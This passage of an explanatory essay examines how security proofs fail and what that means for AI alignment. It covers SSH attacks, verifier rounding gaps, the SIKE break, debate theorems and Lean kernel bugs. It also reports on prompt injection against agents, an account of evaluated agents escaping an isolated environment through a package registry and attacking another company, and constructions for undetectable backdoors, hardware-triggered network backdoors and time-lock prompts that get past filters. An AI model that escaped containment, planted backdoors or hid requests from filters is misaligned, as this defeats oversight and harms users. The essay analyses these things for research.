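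Each side of an SSH connection counts the packets it sends and receives, and includes the count in the MAC. If a packet goes missing, the two counts should disagree and the next MAC should fail. But the count begins with the first unencrypted messages and doesn't restart when encryption begins. An attacker can insert a message that SSH ignores into the unencrypted part, which makes the client's count one too high, and then delete the first encrypted packet from the server, so that the counts agree again. This lets the attacker remove the message in which the server announces optional features, which turns off a protection that OpenSSH had just added against attackers who study the timing of keystrokes. In a scan of the internet, 71.6 percent of SSH servers supported a vulnerable mode.

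The 2016 proofs assumed that both counts are zero when encryption begins, and Bäumer and colleagues found the same assumption in the analysis by Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre. The main text of the 2016 paper left out the relevant pseudocode, so readers had to look for the assumption in a separate document. The model covered only the encrypted channel, so it could not represent a message that an attacker inserts before encryption begins.

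In *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH*, Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann (2026) let the attacker set the packet counts. Of the three modes that the 2016 paper proved secure, only AES-GCM remains secure in their model, even if the attacker chooses the messages. The other two fail even if the attacker sees only ciphertext. They also found a previously unpublished attack on the integrity of the older CBC mode. Their model still leaves out the application that uses SSH, which makes some modes look less secure than they are. Deleting a packet in certain modes garbles the next one, which usually makes the application fail, but the model counts the deletion as a complete success for the attacker.

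### Networks that run in rounded arithmetic

Most verifiers for image classifiers prove statements about the neural network as a function of real numbers. The computer that runs the network uses floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so it rounds after each step.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this difference to find counterexamples to the proofs of MIPVerify, a verifier that is supposed either to prove that every picture within a given distance keeps the label or to produce one that doesn't. They tested networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. First they darkened a picture until the verifier only just certified it, so that reducing the brightness by another one part in ten million would have made certification fail. Then they used the verifier to find the allowed picture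 on which the correct label wins by the smallest margin. That margin was so close to zero that rounding errors in the running network could reverse it. They made tiny random changes to this picture, keeping those that helped, until the network mislabeled a picture inside the region that the verifier had certified.

Jia and Rinard produced these failures in several implementations of the same network on ordinary processors and graphics chips. Each implementation rounds differently, so each needed its own image. The failures occur only at the very edge of the certified region. Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers guard against them by requiring a margin larger than any possible rounding error, or that developers use networks whose numbers are coarse enough for exact calculation.

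*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed that a verifier can allow for its own rounding and still fail to cover the network people use. Many verifiers do allow for it, and their bounds on the real-number function are correct. But the network in use also rounds, so its output can depend on the order in which it adds numbers. In single precision, a common format with about seven decimal digits, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, and subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Both calculations follow the rules of the format, and a chip that adds many numbers in parallel may use a different order on each run.

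A verifier might check this sum by computing a lower and an upper bound at each step, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. If it subtracts first, no rounding occurs and both bounds are 1, which is correct for the real-number function, but the deployed network may still get 0.

An attacker who supplies the network can build in a sum whose value depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic. The network behaves normally while the sum matches its value on paper. When the real hardware produces a different value, the network switches to other behaviour, such as reversing its labels for most pictures. Because the hardware triggers the switch, no search over pictures using the network on paper will find it. Szász and colleagues report that all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to such networks. Verifying in exact arithmetic doesn't help, since the result is still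 about the network on paper.

They restate the problem so that a proof must cover every output the deployed network could produce, whatever order the hardware runs the operations in. Such a proof would close the gap, but they argue that it takes much more computation, and they know of no existing method that is sound when the order varies at random. Work continues on certificates that account for floating-point hardware, including *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). Fixed-point numbers avoid much of the difficulty because engineers can bound their rounding error.

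### Agents that read untrusted text

An AI agent uses tools such as a web browser or an email program, and it reads text written by strangers. An attacker can hide instructions for the agent in that text, a technique known as prompt injection. Developers can train the underlying model to ignore such instructions, but Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that training gives only a statistical assurance. Even if a model refuses forbidden actions 99 percent of the time, attackers can look for inputs that make it fail.

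CaMeL, a 2025 design for protecting agents, relies on conventional software instead. The agent first writes a program to carry out the user's request. Standard security analysis can then check which steps the program takes and which data reach which tools. Say a user asks for a summary of the week's emails. The program fetches and summarises the emails but has no step that sends anything. An email containing the sentence "forward all of this to the following address" can't add such a step, because the program is already written and treats the email as data.

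This protection depends on tools with a clear meaning, such as "send this text to this address". A browser agent works by clicks and keystrokes, which are hard for a checker to interpret, since the same click may open a menu or make a payment. Christodorescu and colleagues describe another design, ceLLMate, which checks the requests that the browser sends to websites, because every click that affects a site eventually produces a request.

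Checks on where data goes don't automatically cover side channels. If a program downloads the same public image from a website once for each patient on a private list, no name leaves the computer, but the website's owner can count the downloads and learn how many patients there are. If the program stops with an error whenever a particular record is missing, anyone waiting for its next request learns whether the record exists. A designer who thinks of these channels can treat whether a request happens as data too, and block the request when that depends on something private, but many harmless programs would then fail the check.

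The email example also shows a channel that runs through the user. The hidden sentence can't make the program send anything, but other text in the same email can distort the summary, and the user may act on the distorted summary. The guarantee covers what the program does but not how the user responds.

### Which channels an alignment proof would have to cover

A proof that an AI system is safe would have to deal with all of these. The verified network examples show that a proof about the system's calculations must use the same arithmetic as the hardware. If the system holds secrets, or if people rely on keeping it from communicating, the proof must also account for timing and power consumption.

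Other software is harder to describe because there is so much of it and it changes often. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating left an isolated environment that the company had tested. The agents got out through a package registry with limited internet access and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Kang and Kim use the case to ask when a list of ways out can be complete. A monitor that blocks forbidden actions works only if every way out passes through it. If there are finitely many ways out and engineers can list them, the engineers can check each one, and the remaining risk is that the list doesn't match the deployed system. If nobody can list them, the claim is about every possible path, and no number of tests can establish it. A proof still can, without examining the paths one by one, by identifying a property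 that holds at the start and showing that no single step of the system destroys it and that nothing forbidden can happen while it holds.

Such a proof covers every path in the description of the system, but the description may leave out something that matters. The SSH cases suggest that an engineer could list every component of a system correctly and still miss a channel, because each component has more properties than any model records. Everyone who analysed SSH in 2002 knew that it ran over a network connection, but they left out that the connection delivers data a few bytes at a time and that the sender can see when the server stops accepting more. Similarly, the floating-point verifiers included addition but left out that the order of additions can vary.

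The SSH models grew mostly in response to attacks. The 2010 model followed the 2009 attack, and the 2026 model followed the one published in 2023. This history gives little reason to think that people can foresee everything a model needs to include. Modelling still helped, since analysts also found faults while building the models, including the new attack on CBC mode. AES-GCM has held up in both the 2016 model and the stricter 2026 one.

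Engineers can also shorten the list by removing channels. SSH could have sent the length unencrypted and protected it with the MAC, and then the byte count would have revealed nothing about the text. Albrecht and colleagues proposed this, but noted that it would show eavesdroppers the length of every packet and make it easier to overload a server with false lengths. SSH does send the length unencrypted when it uses AES-GCM. AI developers could run a neural network in fixed-point arithmetic, or give an agent no network connection, if they accept a less capable system.

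An AI system is useful only if someone reads its output or acts on it, so its designers can't remove the channel through people. Christodorescu and colleagues examined eleven attacks on agents and judged that in two of them a person was one of the weak points. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a guarantee that holds for every human behaviour in a stated set, which makes the choice of set important. If the set includes everything a person might do, it includes an operator who copies the system's output into an unprotected computer and runs it, and few useful systems could be proved safe in that case. If it includes only sensible behaviour, the proof doesn't apply once the system has persuaded someone to do something else.

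## Proofs whose assumptions turn out false

A proof that a system is safe if its operators behave sensibly depends on an assumption about people, just as Rabin's proof depends on the assumption that factoring is hard. If the assumption is false, the conditional guarantee is still true, but it no longer gives anyone a reason to trust the system.

### SIKE

A large quantum computer could factor the numbers that protect RSA, so in December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for replacements that should resist such computers. One submission was SIKE (Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation), which lets two parties agree on a secret key over a public network. It improved on SIDH, a protocol from 2011. In July 2022 NIST announced its first choices and kept SIKE and three other candidates for a fourth round of study. On 30 July two cryptographers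 at KU Leuven posted an attack that recovers SIKE's secret keys on an ordinary computer.

SIKE uses elliptic curves, which have a rule for adding two points to get a third. An isogeny is a map from one such curve to another that preserves this addition. Alice and Bob each apply a secret isogeny to the same public curve and publish the resulting curve. Each then applies their secret to the other's curve, and both reach the same final curve, which gives them the shared key. Alice can apply her secret to Bob's curve only if she knows where his isogeny sends certain points, and Bob needs the same information from her, so each also publishes the images of two fixed points.

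According to *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025), SIKE's security depends on the assumption that an attacker cannot feasibly compute the secret isogeny from public information. The designers derived security against chosen-ciphertext attacks (CCA) from a version of this assumption, using a general conversion that has its own proof. The project's web page, SIKE's *Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation*, still lists a "CCA-secure" algorithm, though that label was always conditional on the assumption. The page also has a warning that SIKE is insecure and that nobody should use it.

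### Finding the key a few digits at a time

In SIKEp434, the smallest version, Bob's secret is a 137-digit number in base 3, so there are 3^137 possible secrets, or about 2^217. The digits of his secret determine the steps of a path from the starting curve to the curve he publishes. Someone who knows only the two ends can't check a guess about the first step, because a wrong step leads to a curve that looks just as plausible as the right one. The best known method was to search for a place where paths from the two ends meet. In *The Case for SIKE*, a 2021 defence of the scheme, Costello estimated that this would take about 2^117 operations even for an attacker with far more memory than exists in the world.

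Castryck and Decru (2022), in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, found a way to check each step separately, using the two points that Bob publishes. The attacker guesses the first digits and uses the guess and the published points to compute a chain of maps that starts at a surface made from two elliptic curves. A theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997 implies that after a correct guess the chain ends at another surface of this type. After a wrong guess it almost always ends at a surface that doesn't split into two curves, and the attacker can tell which by calculating one determinant. Only about ten in every p surfaces split, where p is a 131-digit number, so a wrong guess should practically never pass. This last point is an unproven heuristic, but the program finds the keys.

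Once a guess passes, the attacker moves on to the next digits. Sutherland (2022) estimates in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* that a key of b digits takes roughly 9b/4 chains, because the attacker mostly finds two digits at a time and tries about half of the nine combinations. For 137 digits that is about 310 chains. A lock with 137 dials would be similarly easy to open if each dial clicked at the right position.

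When the attack appeared, the program broke SIKEp434 in less than an hour, and Castryck and Decru later reported breaking it in about ten minutes on a single processor core. Breaking the largest version, meant for NIST's highest security level, took about 20 hours. A smaller puzzle, for which Microsoft had offered $50,000, took less than five minutes. SIKE's designers acknowledged the break, and NIST eliminated the scheme.

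### The evidence for SIKE's assumption

Costello belonged to the SIKE team and admitted to a strong partisan bias, but his evidence was good by the standards of the field. Nobody had improved on the best attack in ten years, whereas a better algorithm broke the first key sizes that Diffie and Hellman proposed in 1976 within three years. Later studies had found SIKE's problem harder to solve than its designers first claimed, so the team had shortened the keys. There were cash prizes for solving small instances.

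Specialists knew the published points were the most likely weakness. Christophe Petit had shown that these points reveal the secret when one party's path is much longer than the other's. SIKE's paths were about equally long, and when Chloe Martindale and Lorenz Panny tried to extend Petit's attack to that case, they concluded the attack was extremely unlikely to apply. Costello's fallback, if such attacks improved, was for SIKE's users to hide the structure of the starting curve. The 2022 attack runs fastest when the starting curve has a known special structure, but other researchers soon generalised it, and Martindale co-wrote an attack that works from any starting curve. According to Alagic and colleagues, attempts to patch SIKE were ineffective or had weaknesses of their own in some cases.

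Kani's theorem was 14 years old when SIDH appeared. Costello had conceded that far fewer people understood isogenies than understood the problems behind most rival schemes. Ten years without progress may have meant only that a fairly small group had been trying, so it was weaker evidence of SIDH's security than the number of years suggested.

NIST tries to avoid depending on any one assumption. Its main standard for agreeing on keys, ML-KEM, assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. In March 2025 NIST chose a second scheme, HQC, whose assumption concerns error-correcting codes, so that one mathematical breakthrough would not leave users without a standard. Many other isogeny schemes survived the attack on SIKE because they don't publish the extra points it used. Anyone who had combined SIKE with an older scheme, as Costello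 proposed, still had the older scheme's protection.

Evidence for an assumption can also weaken gradually. Cryptographers have attacked Robert McEliece's 1978 scheme for more than four decades with modest gains, but Alagic and colleagues think recent progress on a related problem somewhat weakens the case for treating the scheme as an especially conservative choice.

### Debate between perfect players

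The off-switch theorem depends on the accuracy of a machine's beliefs, while another family of alignment theorems depends on how well AI systems can argue. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems take opposite sides of a question and make short statements in turn, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Developers train the systems to win, in the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully.

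The theorem treats the judge as a computer that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only moderately with the length of the question. If this judge reads a single argument, it can settle every question in NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs. If it judges a debate between two optimal players, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

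A board game shows why a second debater helps. Suppose we want to know whether the first player can force a win from a given position. A written proof would have to cover every possible reply, so it could be astronomically long. If two perfect players play on from that position, the result answers the question, and the judge only needs to know the rules. In a debate, one side makes a claim, the other challenges part of it, and they continue until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to check.

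Irving and colleagues also tried this with a weak judge, a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time with random pixels and 88.9 percent of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. But the theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally and that the judge gets the last small question right.

### Errors that nobody can find

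In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people in which one debater had to defend a wrong answer to a question, for example in physics, that the judge could not settle alone. The dishonest debater could build a long argument in which every step looked plausible. The honest debater was sure the conclusion was wrong but could not find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated-argument problem.

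For example, a quick test can show that a large number n isn't prime without revealing any of its factors. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that n is prime, and the judge can do only one division. The debater splits his claim in two, saying that n has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. At least one of these statements is false, and the honest debater has to choose which one to dispute. She knows that a factor exists but not where it is. The halving takes about a thousand rounds for a 600-digit number, and to choose correctly every time she would have to factor n or be extremely lucky. It wouldn't help her to tell the judge that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about any sound argument.

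The example does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes optimal play and an optimal debater would factor n and win. Cryptographers had believed SIKE's assumption, whereas nobody expected real AI systems to play optimally. The debates between people showed how much the result depended on this idealisation.

### Two later debate theorems

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras replaced the assumption of optimal play with the condition that a person could answer the question by following a fixed procedure of T steps, using their own judgement at some of them. Under this condition, their theorem gives a form of debate in which the honest side wins with not much more than T steps of work, even against an opponent who can do exponentially more. The number of human judgements needed does not grow with T.

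The method resembles the halving in the prime-number example, but here it helps the honest debater. Both debaters carry out the procedure. If they disagree about the result, they compare their working at the midpoint to find which half contains the first disagreement, then repeat this within that half. For a procedure of a million steps, this takes about 20 rounds, after which the judge checks a single step. In the dispute over n, the honest debater would present the quick test as her procedure, and her opponent would be unable to point to a wrong step because the test has none.

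When human judgement varies from one occasion to the next, the theorem also requires that small changes in the probability of each judgement have a limited effect on the answer. The more sensitive the answer is, the more judgements the debate needs. The "correct" answer is the one the procedure would give with human judgement at each step, so if people consistently misjudge some kind of step, an answer based on that mistake still counts as correct.

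The harder condition to meet is that such a procedure exists. An AI system may know something from patterns it learned in a great deal of data, but be unable to write out its reasons as steps a person could judge. If the debaters are then free to break the question down as they like, obfuscated arguments are possible again.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, addresses this case. One debater, the prover, answers the question and breaks the answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each claim is true. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. The estimator doesn't have to find the error. If one step in a 100-step argument is false, the estimator can give every step a 99 percent probability of being true. A prover who also doesn't know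 which step is false can't gain by challenging any of these estimates.

The theorem says that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as the opponent, provided that the honest answer has a stable argument. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its steps make little difference to the conclusion. The 100-step argument is unstable. If every step is certain, the conclusion is certain, but if each step independently has a 99 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37 percent. Requiring stability stops the dishonest prover, but it also stops an honest one whose true conclusion depends on 100 steps that the estimator can't tell from doubtful ones. The honest side needs arguments that survive a few mistakes, such as those that rest on several independent lines of evidence. The theorem doesn't settle how many important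 questions have such arguments, which is an empirical matter.

Each revision made the debaters more realistic and added a condition about the questions they debate. Even the latest theorem covers only what happens when both sides play the game well. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving, says a developer would also have to show that training made the system good at debate, that success at debate means the system is mostly honest, that it will stay honest after release, and that the setting tolerates some errors. The debate theorems bear mainly on the claim that success means honesty. The claim about training could fail if, for example, a system avoided trying the honest arguments that training would have rewarded.

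### Testing an assumption

In 2003 the cryptographer Moni Naor proposed classifying assumptions by how easily someone could show them to be false. In the best case, a referee can set a puzzle and quickly check whether anybody has solved it. SIKE's assumption was of this kind. Anyone could download the puzzles, and two days after the attack appeared, Sutherland used it to solve one in front of an audience, which was enough to show that the assumption was false. Not every hardness assumption is this easy to test, and Koblitz and Menezes have criticised proofs that depend on complicated new assumptions that few people have studied.

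Nobody could set such a puzzle for the stability condition in the 2025 theorem, because the referee would have to know the right answers to questions that people can't answer, and whether each answer has a stable argument. Researchers can run debates on questions whose answers they know, but they must then assume that harder questions behave the same way. A partial failure is also easy to miss, because a judge who has accepted a false conclusion usually has no sign that anything went wrong.

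Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, found a similar gap when they wrote cryptographic definitions for AI systems. A cryptographic reduction ends at a well-studied computational problem, but their framework assumes a test, φ, for whether a response is helpful and harmless. They prove that a designer can split φ into separate requirements and meet them one at a time, whatever φ is. However, they say that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness in such complex systems, and that users, developers and regulators may want different versions of φ. Until someone specifies φ, researchers can't spend years trying to refute it, as they can with a cryptographic assumption.

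AI agents add another difficulty. Computer security depends on a trusted base that behaves the same way every time. Many processors, for example, can mark a region of memory as data and will then never run anything stored there, so engineers can reason from that fact. In an agent, the language model becomes part of the trusted base, and the same prompt can produce different outputs. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to building memory protection on a marker that works only with some probability, and they think proving defences secure on such a base is challenging and perhaps impossible. A success rate measured in tests can't serve as a proof's assumption, because an attacker chooses the inputs.

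They advise bringing in outside information that doesn't depend on the model. SkillFence, one system they cite, uses a person's installed apps and visited websites to correct a voice assistant that misunderstands a request. A designer can then state an assumption about the list of installed apps, which is much easier to check than an assumption about the model.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

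Hardness assumptions can also protect the attacker. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir considered a customer who pays a contractor to train a classifier, say one that approves or rejects loans. The contractor adds a hidden check that treats some minor details of each application as a digital signature on the rest and reverses the decision if the signature is valid. Only the contractor has the signing key, so only he can produce applications that trigger the reversal.

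The assumption is that nobody can forge the signatures. If a tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs finds an application on which the altered classifier and the original disagree, that application must contain a valid signature, so the tester has forged one. The proof is a reduction like Rabin's, with the tester in place of the attack program. If signatures are secure, no feasible amount of testing will expose the backdoor.

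A customer who can read the classifier's code might still notice that it checks signatures. The four researchers therefore gave a second construction that hides the backdoor even from someone who has the complete network and its training data. It works only for some simple types of network, in which most of the numbers are random and training determines only the last part. For one of these types, the proof assumes that it is hard to solve a problem closely related to the lattice problems behind ML-KEM.

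*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) applies similar reasoning to safety tests. One theorem assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret, and shows that someone with the secret can trigger unsafe behaviour that no efficient tester could find. Another theorem needs no hardness assumption, only a trigger that is rare in tests and common in use. Suppose the trigger appears in one test in 100,000 but in half of real uses, and always causes harm. For any method of estimating the rate of harm from 10,000 random tests, the average error in the worst case is at least 0.11. Finding the trigger with 95 percent probability would take about 300,000 tests. These limits apply to the worst possible model, and the theorems give no estimate of how common such models are.

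In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it, if the right answers follow a simple pattern. For instance, suppose the right answer is always three times the input and a customer wants the answer for 7. She picks a random number, such as 20, asks the model about 27 and 20, and subtracts the second answer, 60, from the first, 81, to get 21. The model never receives the 7, so a trigger hidden in the 7 has no effect. This defence also has an assumption, that the right answers follow the pattern, but that depends on the task, which the contractor doesn't control.

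### Prompts that filters cannot recognise

Many companies put a filter in front of a language model to reject harmful requests. The filter is usually a much smaller model, because a large one would be slow and expensive. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) uses a cryptographic tool called a time-lock puzzle to prove that this difference in computing power can make the filter fail.

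A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve. Suppose the puzzle is to start with 2 and square it ten times modulo 77. A solver who doesn't know the prime factors of 77 has to do all ten squarings. The setter knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so powers of 2 repeat every 6 × 10 = 60 steps. Ten squarings give 2^1024, and 1,024 leaves remainder 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2^4, or 16. With a 600-digit number in place of 77 and a billion squarings, the setter needs a few thousand multiplications. The solver is believed to need the full billion, one after another, so extra computers don't help. The answer can serve as the key to an encrypted message.

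The attacker locks a forbidden request in such a puzzle and makes the puzzle look like a string of random bits. A program that writes innocent prompts normally uses random bits to choose its words. The attacker gives it the puzzle's bits instead, and the resulting prompt looks innocent. The model recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't tell the puzzle's bits from random ones, so it can't tell this prompt from an innocent one.

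The theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a way of writing harmful prompts for it that no filter running significantly faster than the model can recognise. It assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles and of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. It doesn't cover filters as powerful as the model. It also shows this weakness only in some model, which Ball and colleagues designed to look for hidden puzzles. They reply that a filter imposed from outside, by people who can't inspect the model, has to work for every model. That is a good answer for a regulator, but a company filtering a model it trained itself knows more about that model, so the theorem is less informative for it. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), omits all of these conditions.

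A second theorem covers filters that read the model's answers, even if they run for longer than the model. It assumes a special model and a special definition of harm, which can take much longer to apply than the filter has. That definition might fit a business plan whose damage appears years later, but not instructions for building a bomb, which a filter can recognise easily. A third theorem, about filters that rewrite prompts before passing them on, assumes that text can carry hidden marks that survive the rewriting. Ball and colleagues conclude that auditors need access to a model's internals, because filters without that access can't guarantee safety.

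These impossibility proofs also depend on assumptions. A quantum computer that could factor large numbers would quickly solve the squaring puzzle, although cryptographers have proposed other puzzles based on different problems. If all these puzzles could be solved quickly, the theorems would no longer rule out a fast filter, but that would not show how to build one.

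## Errors in the proof or in the program that checks it

The attack on SIKE did not refute its security theorem, which applied only if the assumption held. Some other published security proofs, however, contain a wrong step, which readers can overlook for years, even after standards bodies have adopted the system.

### Two proofs that were wrong

Internet routers pass on announcements about which paths are open, and each router may need to vouch for what it passes on. If every router adds its own signature, the announcement keeps growing. *Ordered Multisignatures and Identity-Based Sequential Aggregate Signatures, with Applications to Secure Routing* (Boldyreva, Gentry and colleagues, 2007) presented two schemes in which signers take turns and the signature stays the same length. In the first, an ordered multisignature, they all sign the same message, and the signature also records their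 order. In the second, the identity-based scheme, they can sign different messages, and each signer's name or address serves as the public key. The proof for the identity-based scheme relied on a new assumption, that a puzzle known as the modified LRSW problem is hard.

Two years later Hwang, Lee and Yung (2009), in *Universal Forgery of the Identity-Based Sequential Aggregate Signature Scheme*, showed that anyone could forge signatures on any message in the identity-based scheme. They also solved the modified LRSW problem in constant time, so even a flawless reduction to that problem would not have made the scheme secure. MIRI's 2013 post traces the failure to an undetected error in the four-page proof of the original paper's Theorem 5.1, although it names the ordered multisignature as the broken scheme. Boldyreva and colleagues later published a modified scheme with a new proof.

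The error in OCB2 went undetected for longer. OCB2 is an encryption mode, a method of using a block cipher on long messages, that also lets the receiver detect tampering. Phillip Rogaway published it with a proof in 2004, and it became an ISO standard. In *Proof errors*, a list of faulty published proofs, Bernstein dates the discovery of the mistake to 2018, when Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu presented practical attacks.

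OCB2 cuts a message into blocks of 128 bits. It combines each block with a secret mask, encrypts the result with a block cipher, and combines the output with the same mask again. The masks depend on a nonce and on the block's position. For the last block, OCB2 instead encrypts the block's length, combined with the mask for that position, and uses the output as a keystream. The proof relied on a theorem that holds only if no mask is used for both kinds of encryption. But the same position can hold an ordinary block in one message and the last block in a shorter one. An attacker can therefore send the receiver a shortened message with an old nonce, and the receiver will process its last block with a mask that the sender used for an ordinary block.

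The forgery needs only one encrypted message. Here ⊕ is bitwise XOR, E is the block cipher, and A and B are the masks at the first and second positions. The attacker gets the sender to encrypt two blocks, the number 128 and a block M that he knows. The ciphertext blocks are A ⊕ E(A ⊕ 128) and M ⊕ E(B ⊕ 128). He XORs the first with 128 and sends the result as a one-block message. He sends E(B ⊕ 128) as its authentication tag, which he gets by XORing the second ciphertext block with M.

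The receiver computes the keystream E(A ⊕ 128), combines it with the forged block, and gets the message A ⊕ 128. For a one-block message, the correct tag is E(A ⊕ B ⊕ message). The two copies of A cancel, so the receiver computes E(B ⊕ 128), which matches the attacker's tag, and accepts the forged message.

In Bernstein's list, it is not unusual for fourteen years to pass before someone points out an error in a proof. David McGrew and Scott Fluhrer published a proof for XCB, a disk encryption mode, in 2007. Two groups independently pointed out an error in the proof in 2024, four days apart. Bernstein cites an explanation by the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky, who wrote that a technical argument by a trusted author, if it is hard to check and looks like arguments known to be correct, "is hardly ever checked in detail".

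### Leaving the steps to a machine

Voevodsky became an advocate of proof assistants, such as Lean and Rocq. The user writes the proof in a formal language, usually with the help of programs that search for steps, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic. Faults in the search programs don't make the result unreliable, because a theorem counts only if the kernel accepts its proof. A kernel would have rejected Rogaway's use of the theorem about masks until he proved its condition, which OCB2 doesn't meet. It would not have caught the problem with Boldyreva and colleagues' new assumption, because a proof assistant accepts whatever assumptions the user declares.

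Machine-checked proofs looked promising for AI because, as Yudkowsky remarked in 2005, a checked proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten. A human reader can miss an error at any step, so a longer proof is harder to trust, but length makes no difference if the checker's kernel is sound. Yudkowsky was discussing processor designs, which engineers can prove correct by choosing the intermediate results and having a machine verify them. He hoped an AI could do the same for changes to its own code.

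Yudkowsky's condition was that the logical system is consistent. Kang and Kim distinguish this from the soundness of the kernel, the program that implements the system, and neither guarantees the other. No theory of the kind proof assistants use can prove its own consistency, but a single consistency claim covers every proof in the theory, and logicians have studied such claims for a century. The kernel is sound if it never accepts a bad proof, whatever its input. Passing many tests cannot establish this, just as it cannot establish that a sandbox is inescapable.

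Lean has a statement named False that should have no proof. Since everything follows from a contradiction, anyone who gets the kernel to accept a proof of False can prove any other statement. Bugs that allow this, called soundness bugs, are not new. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a LessWrong essay, counted 9 open and 74 closed reports labeled "false" in the project that maintains Agda, another proof assistant. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, notes in his Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?* that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other systems. They seldom affected honest users, who rarely write the strange inputs that trigger them.

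### Lean in the summer of 2026

In July 2026 people began finding these bugs in Lean with the help of AI models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding a bug that let a malicious program prove anything. A finished proof must not refer to a temporary assumption, such as a hypothesis introduced halfway through. The kernel enforced this rule for definitions and theorems, but not for "opaque" declarations, whose contents other proofs can't use.

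An attacker could use the gap only by running code in the same process as the kernel. Lean allows such code, known as metaprograms, because users write their own tools for building proofs. A hostile metaprogram could already get bad proofs accepted in more direct ways, so the fault gave attackers no new ability. It did not affect people who used comparator, which checks an exported copy of the proof. Lean's developers recommend comparator for proofs from untrusted sources.

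The next fault did affect them. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. Mathematicians have believed this for nearly a century, but nobody has proved it. Kumar's file had no gaps, and the kernel accepted it.

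Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described the cause in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean users define a type by listing the ways to build objects of that type. A family tree, for instance, could be a name together with a list of family trees. When a new type occurs inside another type, as it does inside the list here, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its parts used, the auxiliary type left it out, and the kernel never checked the expression the user had supplied for it. A user could supply a nonsensical expression and derive False. Lean's ordinary front end does check the parameter, so a user had to send the declaration directly to the kernel to exploit the bug.

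Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. The developers pushed a fix an hour later and released it the same day, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026).

The file had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. De Moura found two unrelated bugs. nanoda did check the parameter that Lean's kernel skipped, but an older version failed to verify a type name when a proof extracted a field from a structure. In the spot that Lean's kernel never inspected, Kumar's proof had an expression that the older nanoda would accept. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but he couldn't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

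Brossard (2026) concluded in the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that rechecking with an independent kernel had not been sufficient. De Moura concluded that rechecking still works if users keep both kernels up to date. The two agree on the facts, and the practical lesson depends on how often people update. Brossard also built his own proof that 0 = 1. It passed Lean's strictest settings, and Lean's report of the axioms behind the theorem listed none. He quotes de Moura's comment that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

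Lean's developers then reviewed the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists five definite soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five could also mislead people who relied on comparator without an external checker.

### Three reports from OpenAI

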